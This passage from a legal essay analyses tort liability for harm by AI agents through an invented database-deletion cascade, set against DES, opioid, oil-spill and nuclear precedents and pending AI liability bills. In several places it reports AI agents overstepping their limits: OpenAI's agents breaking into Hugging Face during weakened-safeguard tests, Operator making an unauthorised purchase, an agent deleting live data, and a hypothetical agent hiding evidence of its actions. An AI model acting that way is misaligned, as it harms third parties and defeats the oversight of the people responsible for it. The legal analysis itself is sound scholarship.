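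The claim about similarity is weaker, and Lior gives no data for it. DES tablets of the same strength carried the same danger whoever made them. The danger from an agent depends on its model, its safeguards and what its owner lets it do. If two firms run the same model, but one lets it only read files and the other lets it delete them, only the second firm's agent could have destroyed the database. If courts declined to treat asbestos products as interchangeable because their asbestos content varied, they are unlikely to treat these agents as interchangeable.

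The closest match to DES is a standard agent that one developer sells to many firms with the same settings. But nobody owned DES, whereas a model has a developer. If a flaw in the model caused the deletion, the patients could sue the developer without knowing which firm's copy was responsible. They would have to show that the fault was in the model, not in something the firm had changed. Dividing liability by market share would be most useful when an agent had hidden the evidence of its actions so well that nobody even knew which model it ran on.

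A court would then have to decide what to measure. *Sindell* counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriage, and the equivalent here would be agents able to do the kind of damage that occurred. Suppose a developer has half of all AI use but supplies only 5 percent of the agents that can delete shared data. It would owe $500,000 of a $1 million loss if the court measured all AI use, but $50,000 if it counted only those agents. Billing records would give the developer's share of all use, but its share of those agents depends on how thousands of customers have set them up. Some developers also give their models away and have no sales to count.

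### Would better records solve the problem?

Lior's point about record-keeping depends on which state's rule a court follows. If ten people each suffer a $1 million injury and there are no records, the company with 10 percent of the market pays each of them $100,000. With perfect records under California's rule, it pays nothing in nine cases and the full $1 million in the tenth, so it owes the same total and has also paid for the records. Keeping records would benefit a company whose agents are safer than average and hurt a careless one. Under New York's rule, records of what its agents did would not help any company, because it cannot escape liability by proving that it did not cause the injury. Yao's suggestion that courts hold a missing log against whoever controlled it would give careless companies a better reason to keep one.

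Good logs would settle many disputes about which agent acted. METR and Redwood Research could reconstruct much of what OpenAI's agents had done, but in that case one company held all the transcripts. When several companies are involved, each has part of the record, and a victim may need court orders to put it together.

Logs also cannot show what would have happened without a particular agent's actions. If two companies' agents each send a server enough requests to crash it, each company can argue that the server would have crashed without its agent. But *Summers* cites a rule that a jury may treat each of two forces as a substantial factor in the harm if either alone would have caused it.

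Where the records are missing and no exception applies, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) offers another way to divide liability, based on how well each company could have prevented the harm and whether it can afford to pay. That would often make the developer liable, and victims would not have to identify the decisive step. But it could make a company pay because it is rich and capable, even if its agent was never on the system. *Sindell* at least tried to keep each company's payment in line with the harm it had probably caused, and several states still thought that went too far.

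## The opioid litigation: chains that run through other people's choices

DES harmed women whose mothers had taken the pill as a doctor directed, whereas prescription opioids did much of their damage only after several other people had made their own decisions, some of them criminal. When thousands of state and local governments sued the companies that made, shipped and sold opioids, the companies argued that somebody else's choice had caused the harm. A company whose AI agent starts a cascade could make the same argument about loss E in the invented example, the $10 million that firms lost when other companies' purchasing agents cancelled contracts.

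### From the factory to the city budget

A manufacturer sells opioids to a distributor, which ships them to pharmacies. A doctor writes a prescription, a pharmacist fills it, and a patient takes the pills. Some pills end up with relatives, thieves or dealers, which regulators call diversion. Some users become addicted or die, and cities and counties pay for the ambulances, police, treatment and foster care.

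In *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia, wrote that by 2017 more than a tenth of the nearly 150,000 people in Cabell County and its main city, Huntington, were or had been addicted to opioids (Keenan, 2025). The opinion also reports that 1,002 people in the county died of opioid-related overdoses between 2001 and 2018. According to Newsday, the local governments accused three distributors of sending 81 million pills to the county in eight years.

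Every defendant could blame someone else in the chain. Manufacturers pointed to doctors, who are trained to weigh a drug's risks. Distributors said they never saw a patient or a prescription, only bulk orders from licensed pharmacies. Pharmacies had filled what doctors ordered, and most doctors had followed the medical standards of the time, which from the 1990s encouraged them to treat pain more aggressively. All of them could blame the people who misused or resold the pills. Each argument was partly true, but a court that accepted all of them would have left only addicts and street dealers responsible for the epidemic.

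### When does a later choice end liability?

Courts once looked largely at how wicked a later act was to decide whether it was a superseding cause, which relieves the first wrongdoer of liability. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway's tank car derailed and spilled petrol into a street in Louisville. A man named Duerr struck a match and caused an explosion. He said he was lighting a cigar, but other witnesses thought he meant to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if Duerr had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously, because the railway did not have to anticipate arson.

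Most American courts now put more weight on foreseeability, even when the later act is a crime. If a landlord carelessly leaves the street door of an apartment building unlocked and a burglar walks in, the landlord cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. Under the Third Restatement's test, liability covers harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, and burglary is the main risk of leaving the door unlocked.

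West Virginia's rule is especially hard on defendants. As Keenan explains, a defendant must prove that the later act operated independently of any other act and was the only proximate cause of the injury. A distributor would struggle to prove this about a doctor who overprescribed, because the patients could not have taken the pills if no one had shipped them.

### Why governments chose public nuisance

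According to the Supreme Court of Oklahoma in *State ex rel. Attorney General of Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), public nuisance began in twelfth-century England as a criminal charge against people who encroached on royal property or blocked public roads and rivers. It later covered other interferences with rights common to the public, such as ponds that bred malarial mosquitoes and fireworks in the street.

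Public nuisance claims had several advantages for governments suing over opioids. A negligence suit for each addicted person would have required proof of whose pills that person took, and the defendants would have blamed the person for misusing them. In a nuisance suit, the injured party is the community. Time limits also matter less, because under West Virginia law a nuisance continues until the harm ends.

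The usual remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance at the defendant's expense. Huntington and Cabell County asked for about $2.5 billion to pay for at least 15 years of prevention, addiction treatment, drug courts and job training, so injured people would receive services rather than compensation.

Private victims can rarely use public nuisance, because they must show an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Maine's highest court rejected a nuisance claim by non-profit hospitals for this reason in 2025, and New York's highest court had rejected a similar claim by shopkeepers whose street closed when part of a Manhattan tower collapsed. Claims by the suppliers and shop workers in loss D would probably fail too.

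### Oklahoma and Ohio refuse

An Oklahoma trial judge held Johnson & Johnson liable for misleading marketing and ordered it to pay $465 million for one year of the state's abatement programme. The company had sold only 3 percent of the state's prescription opioids, but the judge made it pay for harm from other companies' opioids as well. He did not reduce the sum to reflect the state's settlements with other manufacturers. The state appealed, seeking about $9.3 billion to fund the programme for 20 years.

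The Supreme Court of Oklahoma reversed the whole judgment. It held that a public right is a right to something people share, such as clean water or an open road, and that many individual injuries do not add up to a violation of one. It also feared that manufacturers would remain liable for their products forever. It quoted another court's warning that nuisance could become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". Legal Newsline highlights another reason, that a manufacturer loses control of a product after selling it and so cannot end the nuisance.

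That last reason applies poorly to AI agents. The company in the invented cascade was still running its maintenance agent when the agent deleted the database, and OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, the event behind California's nuisance suit. The need for a public right is a bigger obstacle. The deleted database was one firm's property, or at least its data, and the patients were injured individually. California will have to explain how an intrusion into a private company's servers interferes with a right the public shares.

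Deters (2024), writing for Ohio's highest court in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, held that the state's product liability statute had abolished every common-law nuisance claim arising from the sale of a product. Two counties had persuaded a jury that Walgreens, CVS and Walmart helped cause the epidemic by filling prescriptions without proper controls. The counties argued that the statute covered only claims for compensation, while they sought abatement. The court answered that the legislature had amended the statute's definition to include "any public nuisance claim" of this type, whatever the remedy sought. Health Law Weekly's *Ohio Supreme Court Rejects Public Nuisance Claims in Opioid Lawsuits* (2024) reports that the ruling put a $650 million judgment in jeopardy.

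Ohio's rule would not cover an agent that a developer runs only for itself, because nobody has sold it. A developer that sold the same agent to a hospital could use the rule as a defence if Ohio's courts treated the agent as a product.

### Huntington's two defeats at trial

Federal judge David Faber tried the Huntington case in 2021, heard 70 witnesses, and ruled for the distributors in 2022. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the distribution of prescription drugs. He also held that overprescribing, dispensing and diversion were intervening causes that made the distributors' conduct too remote from the harm.

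West Virginia's highest court declined to say whether the state's nuisance law covered such a claim, so the Fourth Circuit had to predict the answer. In October 2025 it decided that the law did and set Faber's judgment aside. The state's Mass Litigation Panel (2022) had already taken a similar view of causation in another group of cases, rejecting the distributors' argument that no evidence showed their conduct was a legal cause of diversion.

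Keenan thought Faber had misunderstood what federal drug law required. Faber had asked only whether the distributors supplied pharmacies that were in effect part of the illegal market, but in Keenan's view the distributors had a duty to look for suspicious signs in each order. All three distributors set monthly limits for their pharmacies and often raised them. AmerisourceBergen recorded 775 orders above its limit from one local pharmacy between 2007 and 2011, and reported 16 of them to the authorities as suspicious.

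The distributors also had access to data that would have shown which doctors prescribed unusually large amounts. The top 1 percent of prescribers in the county accounted for more than 40 percent of opioid doses in a given year. Two doctors, who together prescribed more than 24 million doses, eventually lost their licences. Keenan held that never having dealt with those doctors did not automatically protect the distributors from liability. Faber had to consider whether the doctors' conduct was foreseeable before calling it an intervening cause.

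In November 2026 Faber ruled for the distributors again. Jenkins (2026), in *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*, quotes his finding that the volume of pills was "overwhelmingly a feature of the evolving standard of care". Most doctors had acted in good faith, and Faber asked how supplying the drugs they had prescribed could be unreasonable. The governments' lawyer said they would appeal.

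On this reasoning, the distributors hardly need a superseding cause, because filling an order based on honest prescriptions was not wrongful. According to *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules* (Beck, 2026), the governments complained that the distributors should have examined large pharmacy orders more closely. Honest prescribing explains much of the volume, but it explains less well why a distributor would report 16 orders out of 775.

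### What the settlements prove

Carrier Management (2025) reports that the three distributors had agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle lawsuits across the country. Together, the nationwide opioid settlements could be worth more than $50 billion. Yet Newsday found no decisive trend in the cases that went to trial.

A settlement is a contract and sets no precedent. Its amount reflects what the parties thought the risk was worth. A company facing a $2.5 billion claim with a 20 percent chance of losing has an expected loss of $500 million, so it might sensibly pay several hundred million dollars to end a case it will probably win. A company facing thousands of such cases may settle because it could not survive losing many of them.

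Governments also take a risk when they refuse to settle. West Virginia settled its cases against the distributors for $73 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge rules for drug distributors in opioid trial*. Huntington and Cabell County went to trial hoping for far more and have so far won nothing.

Claims with a doubtful legal basis could therefore still be expensive for AI developers if enough governments sued. But the opioid settlements involved a harm that had killed people in every state, and the plaintiffs could estimate the cost of treating it. The Hugging Face breach has not caused comparable costs.

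### Losses that spread through a city

Courts also reject claims by indirect victims under a separate rule, often called the remoteness rule. The leading modern case is *Holmes v. Securities Investor Protection Corporation* (1992). The corporation, which repays customers when a stockbroker fails, accused an investor named Robert Holmes and others of manipulating share prices. The scheme's collapse ruined two brokers, and the corporation had to pay out nearly $13 million. The US Supreme Court held that the corporation could not recover this money under federal racketeering law on behalf of customers who had lost money only because their brokers had failed.

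The Court worried that judges could not separate the part of a distant victim's loss caused by the fraud from the part caused by other things, such as a broker's bad management. Judges would also need complicated rules to stop the brokers and their customers from recovering for the same loss. And the brokers could sue for themselves, which would be enough to deter fraud. In loss D, it would be similarly hard to tell how much of a supplier's loss came from the outage if its sales had already been falling.

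*Bank of America v. Miami* (2017) applied similar reasoning to a city's claims. Miami accused Bank of America and Wells Fargo of violating the Fair Housing Act by giving Black and Latino borrowers worse mortgages than others. It said the resulting foreclosures emptied houses and lowered property values, so the city collected less tax and spent more on police and firefighters. A lower court had let the case proceed because these effects were foreseeable.

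The Supreme Court held that foreseeability alone does not establish proximate cause under the Fair Housing Act. Housing is so closely tied to the rest of a city's economy that discrimination may cause "ripples of harm" far beyond the loan, and Congress had not promised a remedy for all of them. The Court required "some direct relation" between the violation and the injury, but left the lower courts to work out how direct that relation must be. In 2019 the appeals court allowed Miami's claim for lost taxes and rejected its claim for extra spending. The city dropped the case the following year.

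Both decisions interpreted federal statutes, so state judges deciding negligence claims need not follow them. Their reasoning would still appeal to a judge asked to make an AI company reimburse a city for the sales tax it lost while the shops were shut.

### The gun makers and Mexico

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the chain was even longer. Mexico accused American gun companies of supplying dealers they knew were selling weapons to traffickers. Smugglers took the guns across the border, cartels killed people with them, and Mexico paid for the police, courts and hospitals.

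A 2005 federal law blocks most suits against gun companies over crimes committed with their products. Mexico sued gun manufacturers under an exception for companies whose knowing violations of gun-sale laws proximately cause the harm. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted illegal sales. Knowing that some dealers broke the law and doing little about it did not amount to aiding and abetting.

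The companies had also asked the Court to rule that the harm was too remote, but the Court did not decide that question. The First Circuit had earlier found the chain foreseeable enough for the case to continue. A developer accused of helping criminals who use its agents could rely on the Supreme Court's aiding-and-abetting ruling, but it would be less useful against a negligence claim, which does not require the developer to have known about any crime.

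### Chatbots, suicide and violence

In chatbot suits, the later choice is often the victim's own. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google.

The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of the case proceed in May 2025. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) explains her reasoning on duty. Garcia had alleged that the defendants released the product knowing its dangers. If so, they had created a foreseeable risk they could control, and they owed a duty to reduce it or protect people from it. Whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death was left for trial, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided it.

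Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a person whose negligence causes mental illness is liable for a resulting suicide if the victim could not control the impulse, but not if the victim understood the act and could have stopped. OpenAI made a related argument when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued it over his death, saying that his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death.

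The Restatement's test is more favourable to the families. If a chatbot's design is careless because the chatbot might encourage a distressed teenager to self-harm, self-harm is the very risk that the designer should have guarded against. A Los Angeles jury accepted a comparable claim in March 2026, when it found that Instagram and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in a user's harm. But that case involved social media companies, not chatbot developers, and as of early December 2026 no jury seems to have decided causation in a chatbot death case. McWaters and Stubblefield note that a California court has grouped many of the suits as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

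Claims over violence are harder because the person who chose to act is neither the victim nor the developer. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. In a Florida suit, OpenAI has denied liability for what it calls a third party's crime. Plaintiffs in such cases will need evidence that the company could have foreseen danger to others as well as to the user.

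### Whom do people hold responsible?

Jurors decide most questions of causation, so their instincts about AI matter. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of those instincts, with about 690 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which an AI system hacked accounts at a fictional bank. They then rated each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the harm on separate scales from 0 to 100, as well as how likely the harm would have been without that party.

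One study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. These were the average ratings for causality:

| What happened | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 |

People held the AI more responsible when it had chosen the method, but letting it choose the goal too made no significant difference. They judged humans more harshly in the same position. When the roles were reversed, so that an AI asked a person for money and the person chose to hack the bank, the person scored above 90 and the AI below 30.

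Another study added a developer to the scenario, one that had either ignored worrying safety tests or skipped them. When the AI chose the hacking, participants gave the developer about as large a causal role as the AI itself, although the developer was further from the theft. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. A developer therefore can't count on a jury to treat its agent's decision as breaking the chain of causation.

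The participants were not jurors, however. They heard no evidence or legal instructions, and the story stated outright what the developer had done wrong. An AI also cannot pay damages, so a jury that gave it most of the blame would still have to decide which company was liable. All the studies used a deliberate bank theft, and people might react differently to a maintenance agent that mistook live data for an old copy.

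### Loss E: does another firm's agent break the chain?

The company that ran the maintenance agent would argue that the cancellations were a superseding cause, since other firms' agents had treated empty schedules as a sign of a collapse in demand. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI would not block this argument, because the ban does not cover other firms' agents.

An English case from 1773, *Scott v. Shepherd*, suggests why the argument should usually fail. Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a covered market. It landed on a stall, and a man threw it away to protect himself and the goods. A second stallholder did the same, and the firework exploded in Scott's face, blinding him in one eye. The court held Shepherd liable. The chief justice did not regard the two men in between as free agents, because they had reacted under pressure from a danger Shepherd created.

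The purchasing agents reacted to the missing data in much the same way. A company that stores scheduling data should expect other software to read and act on it. People have known at least since the "flash crash" of May 2010 that automated systems can amplify one another's reactions. In that crash, trading programs responding to a large automated sale helped send American share prices down sharply within minutes.

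The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free and deliberate human act normally breaks a causal chain. Here the nearest human choice was each buyer's decision to let its agent cancel contracts without asking anyone. The buyers made that decision before the deletion, so it was not a later act that could break the chain. If the decision was careless, a jury could divide the fault between the buyer and the company.

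The answer would change if a person intervened. Suppose the agents cancelled $7 million of business overnight, and buyers' managers approved another $3 million of cancellations after learning that an outage had blanked the schedules. The managers knew demand had not collapsed and cancelled anyway, perhaps to get out of a bad deal. A court could well call their decision a superseding cause. It might say the same of an agent that recognised and exploited the outage, but the company would have to show that such opportunism was unforeseeable.

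Yao compares an agent that departs from its assigned task to an employee who leaves work to run a personal errand, which usually frees the employer from liability. But the purchasing agents that cancelled overnight were doing what their owners had deployed them to do.

The purchasing agents acted sensibly on the data they had, but that is no defence for the deletion either. In Huntington, the doctors' good faith helped the distributors because the alleged wrong was supplying too many pills to meet the doctors' demand. But deleting another firm's live database without review was careless no matter how the purchasing agents responded.

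Jurors might still give the buyers a large share of the fault. Carro and Lagnado divided the AI in their story into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave the tool a higher causal rating than the model, 78 to 69. This suggests that people put more weight on the machine nearest the harm but still treat the earlier one as a cause. Both parts belonged to one system, so the result is only weak evidence about agents owned by different firms.

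Even if the causal chain is unbroken, the suppliers in loss E would probably recover nothing from the company in most states, because their loss is purely economic and the stranger rule bars it. They have a better claim against the buyers that cancelled. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a message from a firm's automated agent generally counts as the firm's own act. If half of the $10 million loss came from contracts that allowed free cancellation, the suppliers would bear that $5 million. The buyers would owe them the other $5 million for breach of contract, and the stranger rule would stop the buyers from recovering it from the company.

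Superseding cause would matter far more if the agents' reactions injured someone. A hospital's purchasing agent might read the blank schedule, cancel a delivery of insulin and leave a diabetic patient without it. The stranger rule does not apply to bodily injury, so the patient's claim against the company could depend on whether a court treated the cancellation as a foreseeable reaction to the missing data.

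## What a statute can change: Deepwater Horizon and the AI liability bills

Judges made the rule that would leave the suppliers in losses D and E unpaid, and a legislature can abolish it. Congress did so for oil spills in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The Act's largest test came in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The oil company BP eventually paid more than $16 billion to people and businesses, many of which had lost only income and some of which had no losses caused by the oil.

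### Lost profits under the Oil Pollution Act

After the chemical spill in *Testbank*, bait shops and seafood restaurants lost their claims because the spill had damaged nothing they owned. The Oil Pollution Act lets such businesses claim profits and earnings lost because oil has harmed property or natural resources. It makes these losses "recoverable by any claimant", whoever owned what was harmed. A hotel can therefore claim the profits it loses when guests stay away from an oiled public beach.

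The Act also spares claimants from having to prove that the company was careless or could have foreseen their losses. The company can escape liability by blaming an outsider only if it proves that the outsider alone caused the spill, that the two had no contract, and that it took due care itself. For an offshore well, the responsible party is whoever holds the lease or permit for the site, so victims know whom to approach before anyone knows which contractor made the mistake. That company must advertise for claims, and people must submit their claims to it before they can sue.

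The Act also limits what the company owes. In 2010 the limit for an offshore well was $75 million plus the full cost of removing the oil. The government raised the $75 million to about $168 million in 2023. The limit does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety regulation. Claimants must still show that their losses resulted from the spill. The Act does not cover bodily injury, so injured people have to sue under other laws.

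In 2011 Judge Carl Barbier, who oversaw the Gulf litigation in New Orleans, applied both the old rule and the new one to the spill. He dismissed most of the maritime-law claims for purely financial loss because of *Robins*, except those of commercial fishermen, but let the Oil Pollution Act claims for lost income go ahead.

### Where BP's money went

The explosion on April 20, 2010, killed 11 workers, and oil escaped for 87 days. BP could have tried to rely on the $75 million limit. Under pressure from President Obama, it agreed in June to set aside $20 billion instead, and in October it formally gave up the limit. It would probably have lost the limit anyway, since Barbier found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent.

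Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the federal compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, took over the claims in August 2010. He soon had to decide how far from the accident a business could be and still recover, the same problem that troubled Justice Cuéllar in Porter Ranch. At first he treated distance from the coast as a reason to refuse a claim, but within weeks he stopped using it as an automatic bar. He also offered quick final payments of $5,000 to individuals and $25,000 to businesses that gave up their right to sue. By early 2012 he had paid about $6.2 billion to some 220,000 claimants. Auditors then found that he had wrongly refused or underpaid about 7,300 claimants, who received another $64 million.

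A court-supervised settlement replaced Feinberg's fund in 2012. BP first estimated that settling with private claimants would cost $7.8 billion, but the settlement set no upper limit for most types of claim.

### Revenue figures in place of proof

The settlement divided the Gulf Coast into zones. Businesses in the most exposed zone did not have to prove that the spill had caused their losses. Most of those farther away could prove it from their accounts alone. Under the main test for the middle zones, a business's revenue had to fall by at least 8.5 percent over three consecutive months between May and December 2010, compared with the same months in earlier years. It then had to rise by at least 5 percent in the same months of 2011. A drop followed by a recovery is roughly what one would expect the spill to cause.

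Suppose a restaurant normally took in $400,000 from May to July, but took in only $360,000 in those months of 2010 and $380,000 in 2011. Its revenue fell by 10 percent and then rose by 5.6 percent, so it would have passed the test even if the drop happened because its chef had left. A growing restaurant that took in its usual $400,000 in 2010 would have failed, even if it would have taken in $440,000 without the spill.

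In October 2012 the claims administrator, Patrick Juneau, decided to pay any business that met the test, even if something other than the spill might explain its figures. BP protested that it was paying for losses the spill had not caused, such as those of a phone shop that had burned down. The Fifth Circuit ruled against BP in 2014, and the Supreme Court declined to hear BP's appeal that December. BP's own lawyers had told Juneau in 2012 that "false positives" were inevitable with a test based on financial data.

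BP was right that some of the money went to the wrong people, but it had agreed to the test to avoid arguing about each claim. If accountants and lawyers cost $20,000 per claim, examining 100,000 claims individually would cost $2 billion, not including any compensation to victims.

The settlement eventually cost BP more than $10 billion. The company put the total cost of the disaster, including the clean-up, penalties and payments to governments, at about $65 billion. BP survived, which is some evidence that liability to strangers need not ruin a company, although few companies are as large.

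Even this Act did not compensate everyone. After the explosion, the federal government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf, and businesses that served other rigs lost work. Barbier dismissed test claims for those losses in 2016 because the government had suspended drilling out of concern about other wells. Firms in loss F that buy extra backups after the deletion would face much the same difficulty under a similar statute for AI, since they, like the government, are guarding against another accident.

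The suppliers in loss D, by contrast, could recover under such a statute, because they lost income when an agent destroyed someone else's data. However, BP's revenue test would not suit them, because if a supplier sells $1 million of goods in three months and loses $30,000 during the outage, its revenue falls by only 3 percent. The test would have to compare daily sales, and the database's access logs could be used to identify the days of the outage.

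Congress would also need to think harder about a liability limit than it did in 1990. If a software failure costs $10 billion, roughly the estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, victims would recover three quarters of a cent on the dollar under a $75 million limit.

### Limited liability in return for a fund

Congress took a different approach to nuclear power in 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability is capped at that total, and Congress has committed to consider what more to do for the victims. In a sufficiently serious accident, defendants waive the defense that they took reasonable care. State law still determines which losses victims can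 recover, so the Act does not abolish the economic loss rule. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers both immunity and no-fault compensation for harm by AI agents, alongside ordinary tort claims. Developers would receive immunity in return for accepting outside audits and disclosing their practices. A no-fault scheme would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. In one of the paper's examples, from February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had built in a safeguard against such purchases. If the safeguard was reasonable, a negligence claim fails, but a no-fault scheme could still compensate the reporter.

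Immunity alone is much worse for victims than Price-Anderson, which limits what the nuclear industry pays but ensures that a large sum is available. According to Wright (2026), in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Without a similar fund, such a bill would do openly what *Strauss* did for Con Edison, and excuse the company when it had hurt the most people.

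### The White House's case for existing law

The Trump administration opposes immunity but sees little need for new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability laws would work better than new regulation.

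Their argument is partly about who controls the risk. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. He argued that if the government took over responsibility for safety, the companies would keep the profits and escape the consequences. He was also suspicious of companies that wanted to help write the rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety together, and Bessent feared this would let a few companies shape policy for everyone.

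Bessent said the companies wanted a "liability shield". That description fits the Illinois bill better than Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, which would not stop a hospital patient from suing.

The administration has since tried to sound more forceful. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force ordered developers to report incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm". Eastland notes that the task force did not say what would happen to a company that refused. A press statement also cannot give the suppliers in loss D a right to compensation that state courts deny them.

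Existing law has the advantage of being available now. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that suits under current law are one of the main routes to compensation while federal legislation moves slowly. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that the common law is flexible enough to deal with new technology. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Courts can adapt the common law only when cases reach them, and so far Hugging Face has not sued and the parties in *Garcia* have settled.

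Weil, the legal scholar who wants courts to judge foreseeability by the general type of risk, thinks the gap is more basic. He warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

For example, a user might ask an agent to find market data, and the agent might break into another company's network to get it. The user asked for nothing illegal. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which the developer did not have, and no one can sue the agent because it is not a legal person. If the developer also took reasonable precautions, a negligence claim fails too. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that such a claim can be narrow because the victim must identify a well-established precaution that the developer left out and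 prove that it would have prevented the harm.

Weil's point applies to only part of the invented cascade, because the company was careless and the patients have a good claim. For losses C and D, though, the law Bessent wants to rely on leads to the opposite result from his principle. The company built and ran the agent, yet it would owe most of those victims nothing.

### Two bills about agents that misbehave

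Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to fill the gap for hacking. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would expose both developers and the businesses that use agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley plainly had cascades in mind at the September hearing, where he talked about agents that "crash a hospital ER" or shut down a bank.

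It is less clear how careless a developer would have to be to be liable. Roll Call describes liability for "reckless" design and deployment, while Stanciuc describes liability for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. A reckless company knows about a serious risk and ignores it, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. To prove recklessness, Hugging Face's lawyers would focus on what OpenAI knew from the events of May and June. Under a reasonableness standard, they could rely on the decision to run hacking tests with weakened safeguards and an imperfect barrier to the internet, whatever OpenAI's managers knew.

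Either version would help Hugging Face meet the "knowingly" requirement in California's computer crime law. It would probably not help the maintenance agent's victims, because the agent's mistaken deletion would hardly count as hacking.

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broader proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

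This directly addresses Weil's example, because the victim of the break-in would no longer need to identify a precaution that should have been taken. It would also help the patients in loss B, who could skip the dispute over what a careful company would have done and argue only about whether the agent had caused their injuries.

The suppliers might gain nothing from strict liability. In *East River*, the turbine case, the Supreme Court applied the economic loss rule to strict liability as well as negligence. Unless the CLAIM Act defines harm to include lost income, as the Oil Pollution Act does, a court could find the company strictly liable and still refuse to compensate the suppliers for their lost income.

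The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, has published model bills that states could adopt. Its *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence about training and safety decisions. The bill would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, so it might not cover the $100 million cascade. The institute's *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) describes a bill that covers smaller harms and would stop developers from arguing that a model "acted on its own", as section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code already does.

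### The AI LEAD Act and the word "individual"

Hawley also sponsors the *AI LEAD Act*, the bill that would most help people with purely financial losses. He and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It treats AI systems as products and would let victims sue in federal court. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury" and does not require injury to the victim's own body or property, so the database owner would not have to persuade a judge that data counts as property.

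The bill still keeps several requirements of ordinary tort law. A victim must usually prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, or that the product was defective when the developer sold or distributed it. Either way, the victim must also prove proximate cause. For a design claim, the victim must normally identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The patients could point to a version of the agent that asks a person before it deletes shared data.

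The bill lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself, under the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants to bring into negligence. It also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, which would make it harder for a developer to attribute an agent's surprising decision to someone else.

The bill's drafting creates three difficulties for the victims of the cascade. The first is that the bill defines a developer to include a company that builds an AI system for its own use, but its test for a defective design applies to the product "at the time of sale or distribution". The company in the example never sold its maintenance agent, and OpenAI never sold the research model that attacked Hugging Face. A court might read the test in a way that covers these systems, or it might decide that the claim fails.

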